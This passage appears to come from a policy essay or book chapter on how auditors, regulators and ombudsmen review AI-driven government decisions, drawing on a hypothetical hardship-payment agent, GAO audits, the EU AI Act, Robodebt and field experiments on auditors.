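National auditors have tested individual decisions, mostly in work that was not about AI. In 2014 GAO investigated the federal health insurance marketplace, which checks much of an applicant's information by computer. GAO staff applied online or by telephone under 12 invented identities, and the marketplace approved subsidised cover for 11 of them. Reading the marketplace's written procedures would have shown the auditors only how the checks were supposed to work.

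Auditors could send invented applications to the hardship-payment agent too. They would need the population register's staff to help create the identities, because the agent looks up every applicant. GAO's undercover applicants tested whether the system would pay people it shouldn't. An auditor could also invent people who are clearly in need, such as a tenant with an eviction notice but no bank statement, and see whether the agent refuses them.

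Every year, officials at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions re-examine a random sample of benefit claims to estimate how much the department overpays and underpays. The national auditor uses these estimates when it gives its opinion on the department's accounts, and has attached a formal reservation to the accounts for more than 30 years because of fraud and error. The department does the detailed checking and the auditor judges whether the estimates are sound, which takes the auditor far less work than re-examining the claims itself.

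Some of the most direct evidence on government algorithms has come from outside the audit institutions. In February 2026, inspectors from the Dutch justice ministry criticised the probation service for using error-ridden algorithms to assess offenders' risk of committing new crimes. The service uses them in some 44,000 cases a year, according to DutchNews (2026). Checking only who has access to an algorithm can miss a fault in the calculation that may distort thousands of scores.

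Auditors of AI usually don't test individual decisions, for understandable reasons. Testing a decision requires a usable record, which the Netherlands Enterprise Agency and the police partly lacked, and a criterion for the right answer. It is slow and requires people who know both the technology and the benefit rules. Auditors may also worry about doing the work of appeal tribunals, but that worry seems manageable because they can sample decisions to estimate an error rate without ruling on anyone's claim.

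### An audit of the hardship-payment agent

Suppose a national auditor examines a month of work in which the hardship-payment agent made 6,000 payments, totalling €4 million, and 4,000 refusals. She starts with the controls and finds that 40 people can rewrite the agent's instructions, although only six need to. This is a risk, but she does not yet know whether anyone misused this access or accidentally made a harmful change.

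In the accounts, she then finds sixty payments with no decision record. At the average payment of about €667, they total roughly €40,000, or 1% of the month's spending. She would count them as uncertainties under the Dutch method. Refusals are harder to examine this way because an audit of spending starts from payments the agency made. It does not include a woman in a shelter whom the agent refused for lack of a bank statement.

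To find cases like hers, the auditor draws 400 refusals at random and has experienced caseworkers decide each one afresh without seeing the agent's answer. The auditor then sorts the refusals into those no reasonable official could defend, those within the agency's discretion, and those that can't be judged because the record lacks the evidence. Suppose 6 are indefensible, 354 are defensible and 40 can't be judged. Scaled up to all 4,000 refusals that month, this gives between 60 and 460 indefensible decisions, depending on how many of the unclear ones were indefensible, before allowing for sampling error. Better records would narrow this range much more than a larger sample would.

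The auditor can next use her access to the whole agency and its ministry to look for a cause. If most of the indefensible refusals involve missing bank statements, she can check whether the agency told the agent to insist on them, whether the vendor had set it up that way, or whether the ministry had pressed for fewer fraudulent claims. She might find that managers judge the agent by how many cases it closes each day, which rewards quick refusals of incomplete applications and would explain why people went without money.

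Last, she can ask whether the payments relieved hardship. Three months later, her staff contact the 400 refused applicants and a similar number of people the agent paid, and ask about rent, heating and food. Evictions among those refused show hardship that the agency's figures on speed and cost don't measure. They don't prove the refusals wrong, since the money might not have prevented the evictions.

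| Audit work | What the auditor might report | Would she find the woman in the shelter? |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness | The agency has an AI strategy but too few specialists | No |
| Controls | 40 people can rewrite the instructions, and six need to | No |
| Accounts | 60 payments have no decision record | No, because the agent paid her nothing |
| Decisions | 6 of 400 sampled refusals were indefensible | Only if the sample includes her or someone like her |
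| Effects | 30 of 400 refused applicants lost their homes within three months | Only if she is in the sample and staff can reach her |

The auditor can also describe patterns in the decisions she considers defensible. She might tell parliament that the agent pays larger sums to fewer people, or that single applicants wait twice as long as families. The agent's instruction permits both patterns, so she cannot call either an error. Members of parliament who dislike a pattern can give the agency a clearer instruction.

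## Independent regulators, ombudsmen and outside auditors

A national auditor chooses what to examine, and a refused applicant usually cannot make the auditor look at her case. She can complain to an ombudsman, or to a regulator if she thinks the agency broke a law that the regulator enforces. Private firms that audit AI developers never see her application.

### How regulators review without giving orders

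EU data protection law gives national regulators investigative, advisory and corrective powers. Regulators can investigate by demanding documents and auditing how an organisation handles personal data, and advise by publishing opinions on a practice or a bill. Neither investigating nor advising changes a decision. The corrective powers include non-binding warnings, as well as orders, fines and bans on using data.

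If a regulator finds that the hardship-payment agent reads twelve months of bank statements when three would be enough, it can report this or order the agency to stop collecting the other nine. The order would still let the agency decide which applicants to pay. Because an order may follow if the agency ignores the report, the agency has more reason to listen to a regulator than to a university.

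The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, also coordinates the country's supervision of algorithms. Its department for this work started in January 2023, according to the authority's *AI and Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2024), and publishes regular reports on risks across the country. The third report, *AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2024), has a chapter on systems that profile and select people, and on the use of random samples. The sixth, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), covers recruitment, where employers and job applicants increasingly use AI.

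Such reports can reach agencies that nobody has complained about. But a benefits agency can agree with a chapter on profiling and still assume that it is about other agencies. The authority has criticised some bodies more directly. DutchNews reported in 2024 that the authority had called a fraud algorithm at DUO, which pays student grants, "discriminatory in nature without any substantiation". It had also criticised the Employee Insurance Agency for illegally using algorithms to look for fraud in unemployment benefits.

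In March 2026 the Dutch data protection authority urged the country's new government to implement the EU's AI Act faster. According to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026), the authority was worried about slow progress on supervision, standards and registration, and had found that organisations often mislabel AI systems as algorithms. Mislabelling matters because the Act covers only AI systems.

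### The right to demand documents under Article 77

The EU's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including decisions on who qualifies for essential public benefits. Article 77 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, obtain the documentation the Act requires for a high-risk system if they need it for their work. An equality body could ask for the hardship-payment agent's technical documentation without first proving discrimination. If the documents didn't settle whether the agent discriminates, the body could ask the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act, to organise technical tests. Article 77 provides only access, so any power to act on the documents has to come from other laws.

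Officials and rights bodies have differed over how easy it should be to request documents. IHREC's *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment on EU Interpretative Note*, from Ireland's human rights and equality commission, points out that the 2024 text does not demand a "reasoned request", and objects to adding that condition through official guidance. The European Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the Act included the condition and routed requests through the market surveillance authority. Requiring reasons could be a problem because an equality body often wants documents to find out whether it has any reason for suspicion.

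The EU adopted the AI Omnibus, which amends the AI Act, on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), a guide by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The Act keeps its overall structure and risk-based approach, as Fazlioglu notes in *Rewriting the rules of AI* (2026), but the duties for high-risk systems will apply later. The European Commission had said they would start in August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the system. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefit decisions, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

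The delay weakens Article 77, because a rights body cannot obtain documents that nobody has to produce yet. In the 16 extra months, the hardship-payment agent would decide 160,000 applications. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, calls the law "a rollback of AI safeguards before they even apply". Until the duties start, a data protection regulator can still demand records, but only in connection with personal data.

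### One regulator or many

In September 2026 the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single AI regulator. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* describes the current law as fragmented and says regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor block them. According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, the proposed body would write codes of practice, impose sanctions and give people one place to raise concerns about AI. It could also withdraw risky systems (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026, *AI & Human Rights*), so its powers would go well beyond non-binding review. The government's reply was due by 14 November.

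At least 13 British regulators already have some responsibility for AI. Those who gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February preferred a coordinating body over a "super-regulator", according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). The data protection regulator told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026).

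Regulators have an obvious interest in keeping their powers, but people without that interest agree with them. Lord Harper, a Conservative former minister, told peers in June that existing regulators should apply shared principles and that he did not want a single AI regulator (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Ludlam and colleagues worry that a central body would lack specialist knowledge of each sector. In an earlier inquiry, the Committee on Standards in Public Life also saw no need for a new regulator, but it doubted that the existing ones could cope without guidance from a central body, according to Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI "regulatory assurance body"*.

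If existing regulators oversee the hardship-payment agent, the data protection regulator could ask why it reads bank statements, and the equality regulator could ask whether it refuses more women than men. But neither is responsible for checking whether the agent relieves hardship. A single AI regulator would know how to re-run the agent's decisions, but it would have to learn what caseworkers know about shelters, evictions and irregular wages. A central team that lends technical staff to the existing regulators seems better for decisions like these. The committee's case is stronger for testing models before release, which benefits and equality specialists cannot do.

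### From one complaint to a finding about the whole system

Finland's tax authority used to decide many cases entirely by computer. It billed one man for tax he had already paid, plus a 20% surcharge and a late-payment penalty. The authority cancelled the charge when he asked for a correction, which would have ended an ordinary appeal. But he and other taxpayers had complained to the parliamentary ombudsman, whose deputy asked the authority in 2018 to explain how it reached such decisions.

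In November 2019 she concluded that the automated procedure had no sufficiently precise basis in law (Hirvonen 2022). She also doubted that any official could be accountable for decisions no official had made, and called for legislation. A general law that took effect on 1 May 2023 allows automated decisions only where the matter does not require individual consideration, according to *Automated decision-making* by the pension insurer Varma. The law would probably rule out using an agent that has to judge whether someone's hardship is "genuine".

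The fault in an Australian system was harder to see. Job seekers there have to complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Until April 2022, the law required officials to reduce or cancel the payments of anyone who persistently failed to do so without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official could spare, for example, somebody who missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day. But nobody changed the computer system, which still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that a job seeker had no reasonable excuse, without anyone considering whether that was appropriate.

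The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) traces the mistake through two agencies' files. Policy staff at the employment department, DEWR, assumed its lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the new wording. Services Australia, which pays the benefits, asked what removing "must" would mean and said it was "critically important" to meet. DEWR replied that it wanted to support existing processes, not change them, and Services Australia raised no further concerns.

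Later checks missed the fault too. DEWR tested whether the software followed its business rules, but the ombudsman could not establish that anyone had tested it against the law. Services Australia looked for decisions that the law did not support, but its staff assumed the automatic cancellations were lawful. A single job seeker's file would have shown a recorded failure followed by a cancellation, with nothing obviously missing.

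Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on another issue. Two months before, a royal commission had reported on Robodebt, an earlier unlawful scheme that used automation to claim welfare debts. DEWR did not pause the cancellations until July 2024. By then 964 people had unlawfully lost their payments, each for four weeks.

Accounts differ on what started the investigation. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS, 2025) says the ombudsman acted on its December 2024 complaint. The ombudsman's report calls the inquiry an own-motion investigation, which an ombudsman can open without a complaint, and records that DEWR's head had disclosed the problem two days before ACOSS wrote. Neither account says that a complaint from an affected job seeker exposed the fault.

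The ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful and recommended that DEWR not resume them until it had corrected the errors. He could not restore payments himself. DEWR accepted all his recommendations, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025).

He then examined how the department was making amends. By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received a total of about A$873,000. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) calls the process unfair, because people who wanted more had to find old records to prove losses that the agency had caused.

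Suppose the woman in the shelter complains about the hardship-payment agent. The ombudsman's investigator asks for the decision record, sees the reason "income not proven", and asks why the agent disregarded the shelter's letter. The agency may offer to pay her €400 to close the case. A good investigator would welcome the payment but also ask for every other refusal of an applicant who sent a shelter's letter. If the agency finds 60 in six months, the ombudsman can report the pattern and recommend that the agency reopen all 60 cases. For this to work, the ombudsman needs the power to look beyond the original complaint, and the agency needs searchable records.

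### Who does not complain

Many people who wrongly lose money do not complain. First Nations people made up 46% of the Australians who unlawfully lost their payments, but averaged 16% of those using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy. The ombudsman found the information for job seekers "vague and incoherent", including on how to complain or seek a review. A job seeker might well have known she had missed an appointment, but she had little chance of learning that an official was supposed to consider whether to cancel her payment at all.

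Many people outside this group also do not know their legal rights. In a survey for the Dutch data protection authority, nearly two in five people did not know they had a right to human intervention when an automated system makes an important decision about them, according to PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026).

An ombudsman can partly make up for this by accepting complaints from welfare groups. A shelter that helps 40 women apply will notice a pattern that none of them could see alone. But some applicants have no contact with such a group, and for them an ombudsman has to use the own-motion power.

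### Auditing the companies that supply the models

AI developers know things about their models that a benefits agency cannot easily check. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of AI developers starting in 2028, and California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

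An audit of this kind can help an agency choose a supplier. An auditor might report that a developer tests its models before release and investigates serious incidents. But the hardship-payment agent's decisions also depend on the agency's instructions, the registers it queries and the documents applicants send, so two agencies using the same model could refuse very different people.

| What the benefits agency wants to know | Can an audit of the developer help? |
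|---|---|
| Does the developer test new versions before release? | Yes, if the audit covers release testing |
| Could an intruder change how the agent decides? | Partly, because the agency controls its own instructions and staff accounts |
| Does the agent treat a bank statement as essential? | No, the agency has to test this on its own applications |
| How many of last month's 4,000 refusals were indefensible? | No, someone has to read a sample of them |

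These audits can also go out of date. If a developer releases a new version every two months, about six will appear between annual audits. The agency should therefore ask which versions the auditor examined and check whether it still uses one of them.

Auditors of AI developers could borrow a long-standing practice from accounting. A payroll company that serves hundreds of employers can have one auditor test its controls and give every employer the report. Such reports usually list the checks that customers must do themselves, such as removing former employees from the staff list. A report on an AI developer could likewise list a check for agencies to do, such as testing the model on incomplete applications before letting it refuse anyone. Without such a list, an agency may answer criticism of its refusals by pointing to the developer's clean audit, even though the auditor never examined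 those refusals.

### Capture, funding and the auditor's pay

Capture happens when a reviewer comes to serve the interests of those it reviews. This can happen without bribery if a regulator has no engineers of its own and relies on the vendor to explain how a model works, or if its staff hope to work for the vendor one day. An agency's minister can also weaken a regulator by controlling its budget.

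Reviewers are short of money even where nobody is trying to influence them. Computer Weekly reports that the budget of Britain's equality regulator has been frozen at £17.1 million. The OECD puts the Dutch algorithm supervisor's yearly budget between 1 million and 5 million, presumably in euros. Even the upper figure is only about €11,500 for each of the 433 AI systems that Dutch government organisations reported in 2024, and the supervisor also oversees private companies. IHREC warns that rights bodies can use their powers under the AI Act only if they have secure and sufficient resources.

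Governments can fund regulators through fees on the organisations they oversee, which makes them less dependent on a minister. Britain's data protection regulator gets most of its income this way. But a regulator may come to depend on a few large companies if they pay most of the fees and can threaten to leave. The Open Rights Group, a British privacy campaign group, wants an AI watchdog that is independent of government and industry, adequately funded and accountable to parliament, according to MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026). Parliament could protect such a body by setting its budget for several years at a time, so that an unwelcome report would not lead to a funding cut the next year.

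Private auditors have a more direct conflict of interest when the companies they examine choose and pay them. If a developer pays an auditor €1 million a year, an auditor who writes a damning report risks losing that income to a more lenient competitor. A higher fee increases the temptation to be lenient. A registry can help buyers identify auditors, and can deter flattering reports if officials strike off the auditors who write them, but it does not by itself change who chooses the auditor.

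A public body could instead collect fees from all developers, assign the auditors and have a second team recheck some of the audits. A field experiment with pollution auditors in India supports such changes.

Paid auditors do sometimes deliver bad news. The consulting firm Deloitte, which reviewed DEWR's computer system for the department, concluded in June 2025 that nobody could vouch for the integrity of the system's decisions. But by then DEWR had already paused the cancellations and the ombudsman was investigating, so a reassuring report would have done the department little good. An auditor whom a developer hires before anything has gone wrong is under much more pressure to find no problems.

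## What makes agencies act on findings that do not bind them

An auditor may prove that the hardship-payment agent treats a bank statement as essential, but only the agency can rewrite the agent's instructions. Some managers will agree with the finding and fix the fault willingly, but managers usually need some pressure when the fix is expensive or embarrassing.

The pressure to act on non-binding findings has to fall on people with something to lose, such as a minister who expects hard questions in parliament or a vendor whose contract is up for renewal. A critical report doesn't make an AI system more careful, because the system has no career or budget to lose and will handle the next application under the same instructions as the last.

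### From a report to a changed system

Suppose the auditor reports in March that 180 of 300 refusals became payments once she added a bank statement, and recommends that the agency accept other proof of income. In May the agency replies that it agrees, names a manager to make the change and promises it by September. The auditor puts the promise on a public list of open recommendations. By October the agency has not made the change, so a parliamentary committee calls in the head of the agency, and one member proposes holding back part of next year's technology budget. The agency changes the agent at the end of November. If the agent wrongly refused 60 people a month throughout, 540 more people went without money after the report came out.

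The agency has several ways to make the change, and each can cause new problems.

| What the agency changes | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Accept a letter from a shelter or landlord as proof | The agent accepts forged letters |
| Threshold | Ask for bank statements only above €600, instead of above €200 | More people exaggerate small claims |
| Model | Switch to a version that reads scanned letters better | Unrelated decisions change too |
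| Permissions | Require a caseworker's approval for any refusal over missing papers | Caseworkers approve refusals without reading them |

The auditor therefore has to test the agent again. She re-runs the original refusals with a shelter's or landlord's letter in the file, and adds refusals the agency has never seen, since its staff could have adjusted the agent to pass the published test. She also needs applications the agent should refuse. If it now pays 150 of the 180 people but also pays 40 of 100 invented applicants with forged letters, the agency has replaced one fault with another. Even a perfect fix helps only future applicants, so agency staff must also find the people the agent has already refused and reopen their cases.

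### When acting is cheaper than waiting

An agency that cares only about its own costs will act on a finding if:

p × C > K

Here p is the chance that people who can penalize the agency for inaction will learn of it, C is what that exposure would cost the agency, and K is the cost of the change. C includes lost budget and compensation, as well as damage to reputation, which is hard to price. Suppose changing and retesting the hardship-payment agent would cost €150,000, and exposure would cost the equivalent of €1 million. If managers put the chance of exposure at 10%, they expect inaction to cost €100,000 and will leave the agent unchanged. At 20%, the expected cost of inaction is €200,000, and they will fix it.

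The condition leaves out officials' wish to do the job well, which can be enough when a change is cheap. Between September 2025 and February 2026, staff of GAO, the US Congress's auditor, wrote to 23 agencies about website faults that affected people with disabilities. They wrote as ordinary members of the public, so the agencies didn't know that an auditor was watching. Fourteen agencies had fixed the faults by May, although 19 never replied, according to FedScoop's *Agencies left website accessibility problems unfixed after GAO flagged them* (2026). Managers may also give less weight to a scandal that will probably break after they have moved to another post, whereas they have to pay for a fix now.

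Most findings never reach a hearing. GAO (2026) reports that its officials testified to Congress 47 times in the 2026 fiscal year, while it issued 663 reports and other products. An agency can lower p further by withholding evidence. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a review of six agencies that had given access to DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. GAO could not establish how far that access extended or whether DOGE had followed security rules, and two of the agencies disputed GAO's authority to investigate.

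Cuts to an auditor's staff can have a similar effect. GAO made 1,173 new recommendations in fiscal 2026, 36% fewer than the 1,833 it made the year before. Its staff shrank over the same period, though a single year's fall in recommendations may have other causes. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* would cut almost 150 more full-time posts.

### Comply or explain

Under a comply-or-explain rule, an agency must either follow a recommendation or publicly explain why it did not. Britain popularized the idea through its 1992 code of corporate governance, which let listed companies depart from good practice if they told shareholders why. The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system, uses a version of it with governments and regulators.

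The rule raises p because failing to respond by a deadline is itself a visible breach. It raises C because the head of the agency can no longer claim ignorance of the fault. It can lower K because an agency that is free to explain can propose a cheaper fix than the reviewer's. For the hardship-payment agent, suppose p rises from 10% to 40%, C rises from €1 million to €1.5 million, and K falls from €150,000 to €100,000. Ignoring the finding would then cost an expected €600,000, six times the cost of acting.

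But the agency can also explain why it is not making the change. If it writes that bank statements "remain an important safeguard against fraud", and members of parliament find that reasonable, a later scandal might cost it only €200,000. At a 40% chance of scandal, the expected cost is €80,000, less than the cost of the change, so the agency can protect itself with a paragraph that takes little effort to write. Companies do this too. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate governance in the UK*, studied 245 British companies from 1998 to 2004 and found that compliance with the corporate governance code rose, but that companies departing from it often gave standard, uninformative reasons.

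A government can make weak explanations riskier for agencies by requiring evidence from them. The benefits agency could have to publish how many fraudulent claims its bank statement requirement had stopped and how many needy applicants it had excluded. The auditor could then publish her own assessment of the reply. If she found that the requirement stopped 20 frauds a month and kept out 60 people in need, the agency would find it harder to defend.

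American agencies have to tell Congress within 180 days what they have done about GAO's recommendations. The Internal Revenue Service has agreed to recommendations on its AI inventory, and GAO expected its response letter in autumn 2026. By contrast, when GAO recommended that OMB, the president's budget office, give agencies examples of AI's known privacy risks, OMB offered no comments on the draft. The White House's science office openly disagreed with a recommendation that it tell agencies which of them had to follow a memorandum on regulating AI, according to FedScoop's *OSTP, GAO still differ on informing agencies of implementing status on AI*. Open disagreement is more useful than silence because Congress can at least judge who is right.

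### Field evidence on human officials

Economists have tested whether audits change behaviour, mostly by studying corruption and pollution. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. A village normally had about a 4% chance of being audited by the central government. Before construction began, Olken had officials tell a random group of villages that they would certainly be audited and that the auditors would read out their findings at a public meeting. Engineers later dug into the finished roads to estimate how much stone and sand they contained, and compared the cost of those materials with what each village claimed to have spent.

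In villages that faced the usual risk of an audit, almost 28% of the money was missing. Making an audit certain cut that share by about eight percentage points. About a fifth of the money still disappeared, probably because the expected punishment stayed low. Auditors mostly found procedural faults, such as missing price quotations, which rarely led to punishment. Villages expecting an audit also hired more relatives of project officials, which the auditors were less likely to treat as theft.

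In 2003, Brazil's federal government began auditing municipalities chosen by public lottery and publishing the results. Some municipalities were drawn more than once, which allowed Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, to compare places that had been audited before with places facing their first audit. Earlier audits reduced later corruption by 8% and made subsequent legal action, such as a prosecution, 20% more likely. Using a model, they attribute most of the reduction to officials' fear of consequences other than losing an election, mainly legal ones. Police and prosecutors could act on the audit findings, although the auditors themselves had no power to convict anyone.

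Auditors also have to report honestly. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For about half the plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy.

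Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of readings for particulates, a form of air pollution, broke the legal limit. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant, and the plants made a modest but clear cut in their pollution, about a fifth of a standard deviation. In related work in Gujarat, many of the same researchers doubled the rate of inspections at some plants, but compliance rose only slightly. They attributed this to choosing the plants at random, because the regulator reserved its penalties for extreme polluters and most of the extra inspections went to other plants.

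These results apply more to the people who run an AI system than to the system itself. Managers at a benefits agency worry about exposure much as a village head does, and they too will take a finding more seriously if a court or budget committee may use it. They may also move a problem to where reviewers don't look. If auditors count only refusals, managers can have the hardship-payment agent close incomplete applications as "withdrawn", much as the Indonesian villages shifted towards hiring relatives.

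Deterrence carries over less well to AI decisions. The Indonesian villages changed their conduct because they knew auditors were coming. The hardship-payment agent isn't stealing, and nobody at the agency may know that it refuses women who apply from shelters, so a warning of an audit would prompt a fix only if managers went looking for faults. For mistakes like this, the information in the report matters more than the threat of an audit. An AI system may also improve much more after a finding than the 8% seen in Brazil, because one change affects every later decision. However, the auditor of a hardship scheme has to judge need, which is harder to measure than the sand the road engineers checked.

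### How often agencies follow recommendations

GAO checks on its recommendations at least once a year and publishes the status of each one. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* for fiscal 2025 gives an implementation rate of 77% after five years, just short of its 80% target. GAO previously measured the rate after four years and added the fifth to allow for slower, more complicated work.

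Agencies have so far been much slower to act on GAO's AI recommendations. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, mostly to complete inventories and write plans that federal rules already required. Agencies had implemented only four by July 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| Recommendations | Share implemented | Measured after |
|---|---|---|
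| All agencies | 77% | Five years |
| Department of Homeland Security | 86% | Five years |
| NASA | 72% | Five years |
| OMB | 50% | Five years |
| The 35 on AI | 11% | 19 months |

GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to OMB's director, gives the government-wide rate and OMB's rate. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Cites NASA Inaction on 2025 Priority Recommendations* (2026) gives NASA's rate, and ExecutiveGov also reports the figure for Homeland Security.

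The AI figure isn't directly comparable with the others because agencies had much less time. But the count was already four in the summer of 2024, so a year went by without any progress that GAO would accept. Agreeing to a recommendation takes an agency little effort. Ten of the 19 agencies had agreed with everything GAO asked of them, but only one of the ten, the Department of Transportation, had carried out any of it.

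The count of four successes is also less reliable than it looks. GAO had asked OMB to publish a roadmap for its guidance on AI. OMB disagreed, arguing that a new executive order from President Biden made this unnecessary, and in July 2024 GAO accepted that the order was sufficient. President Trump rescinded the order six months later, but GAO still counted the recommendation as implemented as of July 2025. Some of the other 31 recommendations may also have become outdated when the government changed, which would partly explain the low implementation rate.

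In February 2026 GAO found that Homeland Security's AI inventory contained the required information, which seems to satisfy a fifth recommendation. *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes the inventory's entry for an app that immigration officers use to match faces and fingerprints. The entry states that monitoring for harm to civil rights is sufficient but gives no results from that monitoring. GAO's summary of the year, published in November, reports that agencies acted on recommendations about AI oversight but gives no number.

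When an agency doesn't act, GAO can write to its head about the recommendations GAO considers most urgent. Results have been mixed. NASA acted on none of its priority recommendations in the year after a letter in August 2025. OMB had 37 in August 2024 and has since implemented 11, while GAO closed eight others as no longer valid. Anyone judging an agency's record should count implemented and invalid recommendations separately, because a recommendation can leave the open list without anybody having acted on it.

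GAO can also take a problem to Congress. It told a congressional subcommittee examining the use of AI at the Department of Veterans Affairs that the department still had not updated its AI inventory as recommended. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report on the Defense Department, GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out earlier AI recommendations. These concern who is responsible for coordinating AI work and for identifying the staff who do it, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. Such an order would bind the department's management but would not settle any decision an AI system makes. Congress may not respond either. Of more than 1,150 matters that GAO has put to it since 2000, 277 were still open in April 2026.

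### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how an agency can carry on despite repeated warnings. People on benefits reported their income every fortnight, and their payment depended on what they earned in that fortnight. The scheme took a person's annual income from the tax office, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported. A student who earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year and then lost her job would appear to have earned A$500 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing and properly claimed benefits. The system would then calculate a debt unless she could prove otherwise, which could require payslips from years before.

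Government lawyers warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. Ministers approved the scheme in 2015 based on cabinet papers that did not make the problem clear. After the department automated the process in 2016, reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

The first external warnings came from the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears appeals against benefit decisions. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, ruled that averaged income alone could not prove a debt, and other members reached similar conclusions. Each ruling bound the department only in the case it decided. The department could have appealed to the tribunal's higher level, where a ruling would have been public. Instead it accepted the unpublished rulings against it and kept using the same method to raise debts against other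 people.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating the Robodebt scheme in January 2017 after a wave of complaints. Its report, published that April, criticised confusing letters and poor help for people trying to challenge a debt, and the departments accepted its recommendations. But the ombudsman did not rule on whether income averaging was lawful, and described the debts as accurate on the information the department had. In July 2023, the *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the departments had misled the ombudsman's office. Officials and ministers had used the ombudsman's report to defend the scheme, so the review probably made the scheme's flaws less likely to be exposed.

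Other warnings had no more effect. A Senate committee recommended in June 2017 that the government suspend the scheme until it was fair, and the government refused. In August 2018 an outside law firm gave the social services department draft advice that averaging was unlawful, but the department never had the firm finish the advice.

The exposure condition explains much of this. Changing the scheme would have been expensive, because budgets had counted on it to save more than A$4 billion. Each tribunal defeat affected only one debt, and hardly anyone heard about it. This changed when Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken to pay an alleged debt, challenged the method in the Federal Court, where a public judgment could have applied to everyone assessed the same way. The government conceded her case in November 2019, stopped relying on averaging alone, and in May 2020 promised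 refunds.

By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it, according to the Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021. The Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. The scheme cost the government about A$565 million more than it saved.

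The government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, some only in principle. Several make it harder to suppress a finding. In October 2024 a new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one, with a panel that can hear cases raising wider problems. The government also revived the Administrative Review Council, which monitors the appeals system. On the commission's advice, it introduced a bill that would require agency heads to help the ombudsman's investigations. The commission also called for a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor and audit them. The government consulted on the framework between November 2024 and January 2025.

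These reforms came too late for the 964 job seekers whose payments the employment department's system unlawfully cancelled. In that case, though, the ombudsman ruled directly on the law.

Officials now have more reason to fear exposure, though mostly after the event. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times over Robodebt, but it could not penalise those who had left. In February 2025 the National Anti-Corruption Commission decided to investigate six people referred to it by the Royal Commission, after at first declining to do so. That September the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million in compensation. Taxpayers will pay for this, so it puts pressure on officials only if ministers or parliament hold them responsible.

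## How reviewers go wrong, and when they should be able to overrule

Reviewers can miss a bad decision or object to a good one. An agency that follows a reviewer's findings will follow the mistaken ones too. The harm from a mistaken objection depends on whether the reviewer can replace the decision or only criticise it.

### What policies ask of human reviewers

Many governments rely on officials to check an algorithm's output before it takes effect. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 documents that call for such checks, including laws, official guidance and manuals for the risk scores that American judges see before deciding whether to release a defendant. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, and fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion. Seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines the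 term precisely.

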